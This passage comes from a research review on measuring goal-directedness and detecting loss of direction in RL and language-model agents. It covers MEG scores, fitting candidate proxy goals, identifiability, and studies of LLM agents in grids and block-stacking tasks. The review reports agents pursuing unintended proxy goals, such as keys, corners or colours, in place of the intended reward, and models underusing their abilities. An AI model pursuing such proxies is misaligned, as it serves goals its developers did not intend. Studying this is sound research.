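The researchers explain that a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The small rise from three squares to four does not fit this pattern. The scores for the best utility found stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does.

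The scores for the true reward more than halved between one square and three, although the policy was optimal in both cases. A similar fall after a distribution shift could therefore occur just because the goal has become easier to reach.

With one goal square, the best utility the search found scored lower than the true reward. The true reward depends only on which square the agent is in, so the network should be able to represent it, and a perfect search would have found a utility scoring at least 37.8. The search probably missed the best utility, as the researchers warn it can.

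In the other experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε at each step and the best action otherwise.

| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

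Both scores fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random, as a measure of lost goal-directedness should. But with only 10% random actions, the score for the true reward has already fallen to 2.4, less than a tenth of the score for the best utility found.

MacDermott and colleagues do not explain this gap. A likely reason, inferred from how the method works, is that the agent's mistakes don't fit the model, which assumes that an agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time is as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. These slips lower its expected reward, and because β is set so that the model's expected reward matches the agent's, the fitted β is low. The model then underestimates how reliably the agent chooses the best action in safe squares.

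Suppose an agent faces two decisions with two options each, and makes a mistake 10% of the time in each. One mistake loses 1 unit of utility and the other loses 10. With the best β, 0.26, the model predicts the smaller mistake 43% of the time and the larger one 7% of the time, and the MEG is 0.46 nats. If the utility function instead makes both mistakes equally bad, the model can predict both at the correct rate of 10%, and the MEG is 0.74 nats. In CliffWorld, the neural network could adjust the utility of every square in this way and also favour the agent's usual route, so the gap in MEG might be much larger.

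If this is right, an agent that acts well 90% of the time can still get a low score for the known reward because of the pattern of its mistakes. Orseau and colleagues' agent model, which treats all wrong moves alike, would suit such an agent better. Trained networks may make either kind of mistake. The experiments used only optimal policies and optimal policies with added randomness, so they don't show how MEG changes when a trained network encounters unfamiliar states.

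### Scores from a few episodes

In the mouse example we knew the policy. An observer usually has only some episodes, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest averaging over these instead. They describe the result as an unbiased estimate of MEG, which is true if the observer chooses β and the utility before seeing the episodes. If the observer fits them to the same episodes, the score will be too high on average, because the fit also captures chance patterns in the data.

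The clearest case is a single observation of the mouse. Whether it moves towards the cheese or away from it, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69. Even a mouse that decides by flipping a coin would get this score, although its true MEG is 0.

More moves reduce the problem but do not remove it. If each of eight moves is equally likely to lead closer to a given cell or further away, the two-outcome score averages 0.54. Choosing the goal after seeing the moves inflates the score further. If an agent moves at random on open ground without edges, with one distant goal in each of the four diagonal directions, the best of its four scores averages 0.87.

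Four random moves have a 1 in 8 chance of all leading towards a given cell or all leading away from it, so A's score of 2.77 is weak evidence of goal-directedness. For B's eight moves, the chance is 1 in 128.

Pooling episodes helps because fitting β once adds about half a nat in total, however many moves there are, which is only 0.025 nats per episode over 20 episodes. Each further number the observer fits can add about as much again, so a utility with a separate value for each of CliffWorld's 40 squares could add roughly 20 nats in total. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the scores in their tables from complete policies, so those scores do not have this problem.

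A simple solution is to fit β and the utility on some episodes and score others. On average, the result cannot exceed the true MEG, and it can be negative. The fitted β must be finite, because otherwise a single unexpected move would give a score of minus infinity. Adding one imaginary move in each direction to the fitting data keeps it finite. After one episode like B, the fitted probability of a move towards the old goal would then be 9/10 instead of 1. A second episode like B would score 4.70, and an episode like C would score −4.09. A negative score means that the fitted goal predicts the moves worse than chance, which the ordinary score cannot show.

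### What the calculation needs

Calculating full MEG requires more than recorded episodes, because the observer also has to run other policies in the environment to find out what utility they would achieve. The observer can do this in a simulated maze or video game with a copy of the simulator, but it may be impractical for a robot in a building.

The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of states. On the small grid, one pass of soft value iteration calculates 25 × 4 × 8 = 800 values, one for each cell, move and time step, and every new β requires another pass. An agent that receives images can encounter far too many states to list, so the observer would have to estimate the values from samples. MacDermott and colleagues accept that this may be intractable and describe their experiments as preliminary. Xu and Rivera cite the difficulty of computing rigorous definitions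 as a reason to train classifiers instead.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that dividing outcomes more or less finely can also change the score. For example, an observer might record only whether the agent reached the goal, or exactly where it ended up.

Finally, a score holds only for the situations in which the observer measured it. Suppose one policy moves right along the bottom row of the small grid and acts at random everywhere else. It reaches (4,0) in four moves and gets the highest possible score. A second policy differs only in the start cell, where it goes up. It leaves the bottom row immediately and scores close to 0, although the two policies agree in 24 of the 25 cells.

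MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, deliberately changing the environment and measuring MEG again. A goal the agent really has should keep predicting its behaviour, while one that only coincided with it should stop doing so. An earlier method, from Kenton and colleagues, relies on such changes and identifies an agent by whether it adapts to them, but it gives only a yes or no answer and requires a person to label which variables describe how the environment works.

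### Work since 2024

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. An agent with limited abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails, which would be impossible if the comparison were with a perfect agent.

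*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* measures how often a language model chooses a best move on a grid and how far its action probabilities are from those of an optimal policy. The agent did worse on both measures as the grids became larger and had more walls. The results did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Comparing MEG across such versions of a level would be a useful check, because difficulty could not explain a difference between them.

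The experiment also shows a practical obstacle to calculating MEG for language models. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probability of its chosen answer was close to 1, so the probabilities no longer reflected its uncertainty. The researchers instead counted how often it chose each move over ten runs per grid. With so few runs, a fitted MEG would be prone to the inflation described above.

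*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) develops the theory behind the measure by applying maximum causal entropy to large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. It averages entropy over time steps, so the result stays finite even if behaviour continues forever. This might work for some settings with many agents, although a population average would not describe Rajcic and Søgaard's two competing mice well.

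*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper about how goal-directed agents respond to human override, answers the objection that goals are only an observer's interpretation. It argues that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because each score is defined relative to specified candidate goals.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG inside a neural network by defining utilities over its internal activity instead of the outside world. An observer could then look for a goal in terms of what the network represents. This could avoid testing goals the agent has no way to pursue, as might happen with an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose network may not represent the coin at all.

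## Fitting candidate proxy goals to test episodes

MEG and the agents-and-devices method can only test goals that an observer has thought of. The training environment is a good place to look for them, because a proxy goal must have led to reward there. This suggests a procedure:

1. List the features that coincided with reward in training.
2. Turn each one into a candidate goal.
3. Build test environments where the candidates call for different moves.
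4. Score each candidate on some of the episodes.
5. Check whether the best candidate predicts the remaining episodes.

The score can be MEG or any other measure that compares a goal's predictions with chance.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features or provide feedback more often. The proxies in their experiments included a direction of travel, a location, the colour of the goal object, and an object useful only for getting the reward.

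### Separating candidates on the small grid

In episode B, all eight moves approach the old goal at (4,4), seven approach (3,4) and four approach the test goal at (4,0). If the observer adds one imaginary move toward each cell and one away from it, as in the previous section, the fitted probabilities of approaching these cells are 9/10, 8/10 and 5/10. On a second episode identical to B, the three candidates would score 4.70, 2.37 and 0 nats, so that episode is about ten times as probable under the old goal as under (3,4).

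An identical episode is a weak test because the agent may just be repeating a route. Starting the agent in a new cell is a better test, but even then, only moves between columns 3 and 4 distinguish (4,4) from (3,4), since every other move leads towards both cells or away from both.

Each of the four moves in episode A brings the agent closer to all five cells in the right-hand column, including the old and new goals. To distinguish between these two goals, the observer can start the agent halfway between them, at (4,2). The agent would then move up to reach the old goal or down to reach the new one. If it moves down twice, (4,0) is the only cell that the agent gets closer to with every move in both episodes.

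On a 5 by 5 grid, (4,4) is the top right corner, so no starting cell can help an observer tell whether the agent's goal is that particular cell or the corner. The observer needs a grid of a different size. On a 7 by 7 grid the corner is at (6,6), but (0,0) would be a bad place to start because a shortest path to the corner can pass through (4,4). Starting at (5,5) separates the two goals, since the agent would move left and down to reach (4,4) but right and up to reach the corner.

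Two other candidates also coincided with the goal in training: the cell four columns right and four rows up from the start, and the cell furthest from the start. The table shows where an agent pursuing each candidate would end up on the larger grid, given enough time.

| Candidate | Start at (5,5) | Start at (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cell (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| The top right corner | (6,6) | (6,6) |
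| Four right and four up from the start | (6,6), where the edges stop it | (5,5) |
| The cell furthest from the start | (0,0) | (6,6) |

The two starting positions together distinguish all four candidate goals, but neither does alone. The agent's first moves may be more informative than its final position, because training episodes ended at the goal and the agent never learned to stay there.

The last step of the procedure guards against goals that fit by chance. If a goal lies diagonally from the agent on open ground, eight random moves will all approach it in one episode out of 256. With four such goals to choose from, the best one will fit perfectly in about one episode out of 64. Brown and Young avoided this problem in their maze study by testing their predictions on held-out pairs of objects.

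### Proxy goals in trained agents

Langosco and colleagues proposed one goal for each experiment and checked whether the agent's behaviour matched it, without scoring a full list of candidates. They considered this enough to show a plausible proxy existed, but acknowledged that other goals might also explain the behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for any tall wall that faced left, although it later ran straight through a permeable wall.

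The CoinRun agents generally ran past the coin when it was not in its usual place at the far right. The researchers counted how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels, and how often they reached the end without the coin on the randomised test levels. The counts therefore do not show how often agents got stuck after the coin had moved, which would be the sign of any loss of direction caused by the move.

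An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To find out how often, the researchers measured how many coins an agent would collect if it could not see them. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels led to an improvement, which grew with more randomisation.

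In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents became better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training. A list of candidate proxy goals should therefore include features that coincided with reward only some of the time.

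In the second maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so they usually favoured colour over shape. The researchers left out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because both candidate goals would lead it along the same route. The 95% range from sampling error alone is roughly 82% to 94%. The paper does not break down the other 11%, which may include some trials where the agent got stuck in a corner.

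"Yellow" may be too broad a description of what the agents pursued, since some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to follow the red part of yellow light and others the green part.

The Keys and Chests experiment rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. Agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

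Occasionally, the agent tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, which appeared in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there. An observer who considered only the chests and the loose keys as possible goals would probably conclude that the agent had lost direction. The candidate goal "go to anything that looks like a key" explains the behaviour much better.

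*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* has since applied a similar test to a language model in mazes containing a key that opens nothing.

### Why several goals can fit

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not reveal an agent's reward function. One is representational unidentifiability, which occurs when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in scale and starting point, which gives an agent no reason to act differently.

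They also include constant rewards in this category. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so no experiment can rule out a constant reward. This would be a serious problem for detecting loss of direction, because an agent with a constant reward has no goal. Comparing predictions with chance solves this problem, because a constant reward predicts random movement and so scores 0.

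Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has tried. The five cells that fit episode A are an example. Amin and Singh show that new environments can remove this ambiguity. If the observer can choose any rules for how actions change the state, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to identify the reward as far as theoretically possible. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

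Langosco and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity can cause goal misgeneralization when the test environment is the first where the intended goal and the proxy diverge.

The identification result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes this and the method's other assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Assuming optimality is also awkward when measuring loss of goal-directed behaviour, because the observer is trying to find out whether the agent still acts competently after the environment changes.

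*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that act partly at random because their objective includes an entropy bonus. It shows that an observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Randomness can help because how often the agent chooses each action indicates how much better one is than another, whereas an agent that always acts optimally reveals only which action is best.

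### When the model of the agent is wrong

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions, including what mistakes the agent makes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines three common models: optimal action, maximum causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(βQ).

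None of these models describes people accurately, so Skalse and Abate work out how far behaviour can differ from each model before the inferred reward is wrong. They call a model robust to a difference if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one, for example because it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that a model that works when its assumptions hold is robust to a difference only if the agent still behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so collecting more episodes would not correct the errors it identifies.

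Suppose an agent prefers the yellow gem to the red line, but its network is biased towards moving right. It reaches the gem in 95% of levels where the gem is on the right and in 30% of levels where it is on the left. An observer who tests only levels with the gem on the left, and assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, will conclude that the agent prefers the line.

Across each level and its mirror image, the agent chooses the gem 62.5% of the time on average, so the observer at least identifies the right object. The observer can also include the bias in the model. If bias and preference add on a log-odds scale, the agent would choose the gem 74% of the time without the bias.

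Assumptions about how the agent plans can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent can collect either a red coin 2 moves away, worth 1 to it, or a blue coin 6 moves away, worth 2, but not both. If the agent's discount factor is 0.8, the red coin has a present value of 0.8 and the blue coin 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66, so the agent takes the red one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer that the red coin is worth at least 96% as much to the agent as the blue one, when it is worth half as much.

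*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies how close the inferred reward stays to the true one when the model's parameters are wrong or the observed policy is slightly altered.

### Limits on predicting new behaviour

A goal that explains past episodes may still not predict what an agent will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on such predictions even for a competent agent. They assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions in the training environment and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results, but not its internal model.

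Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system is then used for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the world fit all the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures would be 40% and 80%. The observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose without knowing which model it has learned.

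In this example, the bound proved by Bellot and colleagues reduces to a simple condition. Suppose that a share q of training patients already had the fixed blood pressure level, and that the treatments worked for shares a and b of those patients. The observer can rule out the treatment with success rate b only if

$$a - b > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here q is 0.4, so the difference would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. If q were 0.9, a difference of more than 0.11 would be enough. The observer can therefore make a firm prediction only if the new condition was common in training.

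An observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any action, whatever the agent did before. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, which supports using several test environments when fitting goals.

A proxy goal makes prediction even harder. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that has learned its own idea of health instead of the intended medical measure. They calculate a lower bound on how much the system could prefer treatment 1 to treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the intended measure, the bound is −0.4. If the system's idea agrees with the measure in at least 90% of the cases that are healthy by that measure, the bound is −0.64. With no assumption about how the two are related, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, so the training data don't help.

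These limits apply to predictions made without test episodes. Test episodes give the observer new evidence, but the limits apply again when the environment next changes. Agents that may lose their competence are even harder to predict than the ones in these proofs.

### Mixed and changing goals

An agent may not pursue any single candidate consistently. In the gridworld with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short training episodes, from always preferring shields to apples to preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended. In the longer test episodes, the agent's behaviour was between these two. An observer could represent this by fitting one weight for shields relative to apples when monsters are present and another when they are absent.

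Another of their gridworlds shows that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal in some states. The agent gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left, and it keeps learning throughout. The researchers measured its affinity for trees at each number remaining, where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 1 is greedy pursuit of trees. Early on, the agent had some affinity for trees even when only one to three were left, and it usually cut them all down. It later learned to chop sustainably, and its affinity was near 0 with one to six trees and rose sharply at seven.

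When few trees were left, the improved agent treated them much as a random agent would. An observer who watched only those states would find no evidence that the agent had the goal of chopping trees, even though it had become better at the task. Test episodes should therefore include states where each candidate goal clearly favours some actions over others.

Some agents change goals during an episode. The observer can allow for this by giving the modelled agent a small chance of switching targets after each move, as Orseau and colleagues did. Suppose the modelled agent is equally likely to start with corner (4,0) or corner (0,4) as its target, has a 10% chance of switching after each move, and always moves toward its current target. The table compares this model with one in which each move is equally likely to approach either corner.

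| Episode | Switches | Score above chance, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out and back (R R R R L L L L) | 1 | 1.9 |
| C | 5 | −6.9 |
| D | 7 | −11.3 |

The journey out and back now scores better than chance, while C and D score much worse. However, the observer should use other episodes to estimate the chance of switching, because fitting it to D alone would give 100%, and the oscillation would look like perfect pursuit of two alternating goals.

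### Objections to listing goals

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods like this one assume someone can list an agent's possible goals, and that this assumption fails outside toy examples. An observer can add detail to a goal or replace part of it with something it implies, for example by asking whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with legally owning it. Each such change adds candidates that the original experiment did not distinguish.

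They also argue that an agent's surroundings partly define its goal. A mouse could learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. The maze agents that learned to find a yellow line may be a real example. In training, it makes no difference whether an observer describes their goal as the line or as a yellow object.

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They also cite research on mice suggesting that animals may represent their progress through a task instead of a particular goal. If artificial agents do the same, a search for one fixed goal could fail even though their behaviour is organised.

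Amin and Singh's distinction suggests a partial answer. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some environment, an observer can test them there. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experimenter could find out. If two descriptions never predict different behaviour, choosing between them does not matter for prediction. But the possible tests are endless, so a conclusion such as "the agent pursues yellow objects" holds only relative to the alternatives that someone has tested.

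Shah and colleagues make a more modest claim that avoids part of the objection. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal or wants anything. The same behaviour can then be consistent with several goals.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which appeared before the critique, offers evidence for a more objective view. It ranked language models by how fully they used their abilities, and the order was roughly the same across four tasks. The paper interprets this as a sign that goal-directedness is intrinsic to a model and depends little on the task. The consistent ranking suggests that the score measures something stable, but the score concerns how strongly models pursue assigned tasks, so it does not help an observer identify an unknown goal.

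Because behavioural tests have limits, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also probes the network's internal representations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such probes could show whether an agent failed because it had misjudged where the goal was.

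Rajcic and Søgaard accept that behavioural measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings. They propose simulating agents in realistic environments and observing features such as persistence without first defining a goal. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways.

### What a poor fit can mean

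A good fit on new episodes is strong evidence that the agent's behaviour is goal-directed, but a poor fit may only mean that the list of candidates didn't include the right goal. Suppose an agent moves at random in 20% of its failed episodes and pursues some goal in the other 80%. The list includes the agent's goal in half of the goal-directed episodes, and the observer accepts a fit only if all eight moves approach a goal chosen in advance.

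If an agent pursuing a listed goal always produces a fit, 40% of the failed episodes will fit because the agent has that goal. Fewer than 0.1% will fit by chance, so a fit is almost conclusive evidence of the goal. The other 60% will fit poorly, but the agent will have lost direction in only a third of those. If the list covered 90% of the goals instead of half, the agent would have lost direction in 71% of the poor fits. How informative a poor fit is therefore depends on how complete the list is, which the observer usually doesn't know.

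When no candidate goal fits, the observer can look for patterns in where the agent goes, add a candidate and test it on new episodes. For D, the obvious addition is "alternate between (0,0) and (1,0)". If this is the agent's goal, an agent that starts at (4,2) should travel to those two cells before it alternates. If it instead moves back and forth from wherever it starts, the candidate fails. The observer could then propose "move right and left from any starting cell", but a fixed reaction would produce the same behaviour, so there would be no reason to call it a goal.

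A good fit can be misleading if the test does not distinguish a goal from a fault. The candidate "go to the top of the map" might fit the episodes in which Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent got stuck there with its visual input upside down. But if that were its goal, the agent would also go to the top when its input was the right way up, and it did not.

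## Telling loss of direction from lack of ability and from a change of goal

An agent that is trying to reach its goal but cannot may move like one that has stopped trying. Suppose an agent on the small grid has learned to go to a goal marker wherever it appears, and a fault then flips its view upside down. The agent is at (0,0) and the marker is at (4,4), but the agent sees itself at (0,4) and the marker at (4,0), so it chooses to move right or down. It is already on the bottom row, so if it prefers down, it will push against the edge until time runs out. Its path does not suggest a goal, even though every move would be correct if the grid were as it appears to the agent.

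Something similar may have happened to the sphere-visiting agent whose visual input was upside down. Before calling such an episode a loss of direction, an observer has to consider whether the agent could reach the goal and whether it had switched to a different one.

### Ability in the test environment

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended goal. Under their provisional definition, an agent is capable if it could learn to do the task well in the test environment quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. This learning can come from a little further training or, for a language model, a better prompt.

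A researcher could apply this test to the agent in episode D by briefly continuing its training with the goal at (4,0). If a new agent needs 10,000 episodes to learn the task and the old one needs 200, the old one already had most of the necessary ability. The comparison is less informative on easy tasks, which a new agent may learn almost as fast. It also measures only what the agent could learn to do, so it can't show what the agent was trying to do when it failed.

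An agent can pass the test and still have no goal. If the agent in D learns the new task quickly, it counts as capable, but it was not competently pursuing another goal when it oscillated. The formal definition has no category for this case. Under Shah and colleagues' informal description, it would be a capability failure because the agent did not show its ability in the episode.

*Focus*, a proposal posted on an online forum, tries to measure the extent to which an agent is aiming at a goal, whether or not it succeeds. For example, the Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to the stronger program AlphaZero, but it would still be trying to win. The proposal defines a goal as a set of states and gives a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Training on this reward produces many policies, including clumsy ones from the middle of training. An agent's focus is high if its policy is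 close to any of these, for example if the two policies choose different actions in only a small share of states.

This distance can be small even when a policy may never reach the goal. For example, a policy could follow a shortest path to (4,0) from every cell of the small grid except (1,0), where it moves left. It differs from an optimal policy in only 1 of 24 cells, so its focus is high, but from (0,0) it can oscillate forever, as in episode D. A commenter on the proposal described a similar case, a long corridor where two agents with different goals have almost identical policies.

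A further problem with including clumsy policies is that an aimless agent counts as focused, because it is close to one of the nearly random policies from the start of training. The author suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps until the algorithm had updated its estimate for every state. A commenter objected that a Go program that had visited every state would be extremely capable, and the author dropped the condition without finding a replacement.

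### Performance relative to ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with clumsiness by measuring an agent's abilities separately. Its score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_0]}{E[R_c] - E[R_0]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's total reward on the task, $R_0$ is the reward from random actions, and $R_c$ is the reward it would get by making full use of its abilities. The researchers applied it to eight language models in four block-stacking tasks:

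- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block repeatedly, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose the two towers and build them. At each step there is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
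- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights, which the model has to measure.

To test how well each model could measure, the researchers asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding recorded errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is $E[R_c]$. They estimated the other abilities in a similar way.

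For example, if five blocks are each equally likely to have any height from 5 to 10 cm, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. If it could measure only well enough to average 16 cm, the same towers would score 1.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task, and the length of the text it had to process did not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but these two scored very highly on it because they built as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better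 than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

A model may score low for reasons other than weak pursuit of the goal. It might fail to connect the parts of a task, although the researchers checked the logs and found this was rare. Its training might also have rewarded short answers, which conflicts with measuring carefully.

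The score is also poorly suited to detecting loss of direction, because the researchers excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. They report that such runs were occasional with smaller models and rare with larger ones. Runs in which a model started to loop would probably have been excluded.

### Mistaken beliefs

An agent with a wrong picture of its surroundings can fail even if it plans well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this explanation with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. At each step the model received the whole grid as text and chose one move. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide and had six densities of walls, from open ground to mazes with no loops. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of width and wall density and ran the model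 ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open ground to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The entropy of the model's moves rose with both size and density. These figures alone do not show that the model became less goal-directed, because harder grids would also have this effect on a model that remained equally goal-directed.

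Rotating, reflecting or otherwise rearranging a grid without changing its difficulty did not significantly affect the success rate or the share of optimal moves (p-values between 0.18 and 0.95). The model was therefore probably not relying on a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

A useless object did affect the model's behaviour. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves brought it closer to the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the attraction was usually weak. It is also unclear what share of non-optimal moves would have approached the key by chance, but it could be around half.

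In another grid with two equally short paths, the model took the one with a useless key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its preference for the path with the key reflects a second goal rather than a loss of direction.

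Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. One based on a small neural network identified about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear one never exceeded about 39%. The most likely positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two moves from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

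| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that, on average, 57.9% of wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. It interprets this as a sign that mistaken beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

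The evidence is suggestive, but the decoded map is unreliable. In most conditions, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than they fitted the map. Some wrong moves would match even a map with random errors, and the researchers do not report how many. The map explains least in the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes.

Changing the model's internal activity would be a stronger test than reading it with probes. When the researchers replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. When they replaced the activity in every layer, the move always changed. Information about the grid therefore affects the model's moves, but it is unclear whether the part that the probes read affects them.

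Other probes tested whether the model had a plan. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about it, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. An agent whose activity can be used to predict several coming moves has at least some plan, even if the plan fails.

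The behaviour looked most aimless in grids where the model could see only the cells it had been near. It backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model, also backtracked and returned to dead ends. Both models reasoned about their current position and hardly ever about their past moves. The researchers left these partly visible grids out because they could not tell lack of ability from lack of direction there.

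### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of an agent's error that comes from variance between runs. Total error is bias² + variance, so the share is 0 if the agent makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the error is the squared straight-line distance between the agent's final cell and the test goal at (4,0). An agent that repeats episode D in every run always ends at (0,0), so its error is 16, all of it bias, and its incoherence is 0. A second agent walks straight to (4,0) in half its runs and straight to (0,4) in the other half. Its average final position is (2,2), which gives a bias² of 8 and a variance of 8, so its error is also 16 but its incoherence is 0.5. By this measure, the agent that oscillates is more coherent than the one that always walks directly to a corner.

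Hägele and colleagues found a similar case when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Incoherence rose with the number of steps, but it levelled off sooner in the smaller networks because at some point they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck, which reduced their variance. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to stay on course over many steps.

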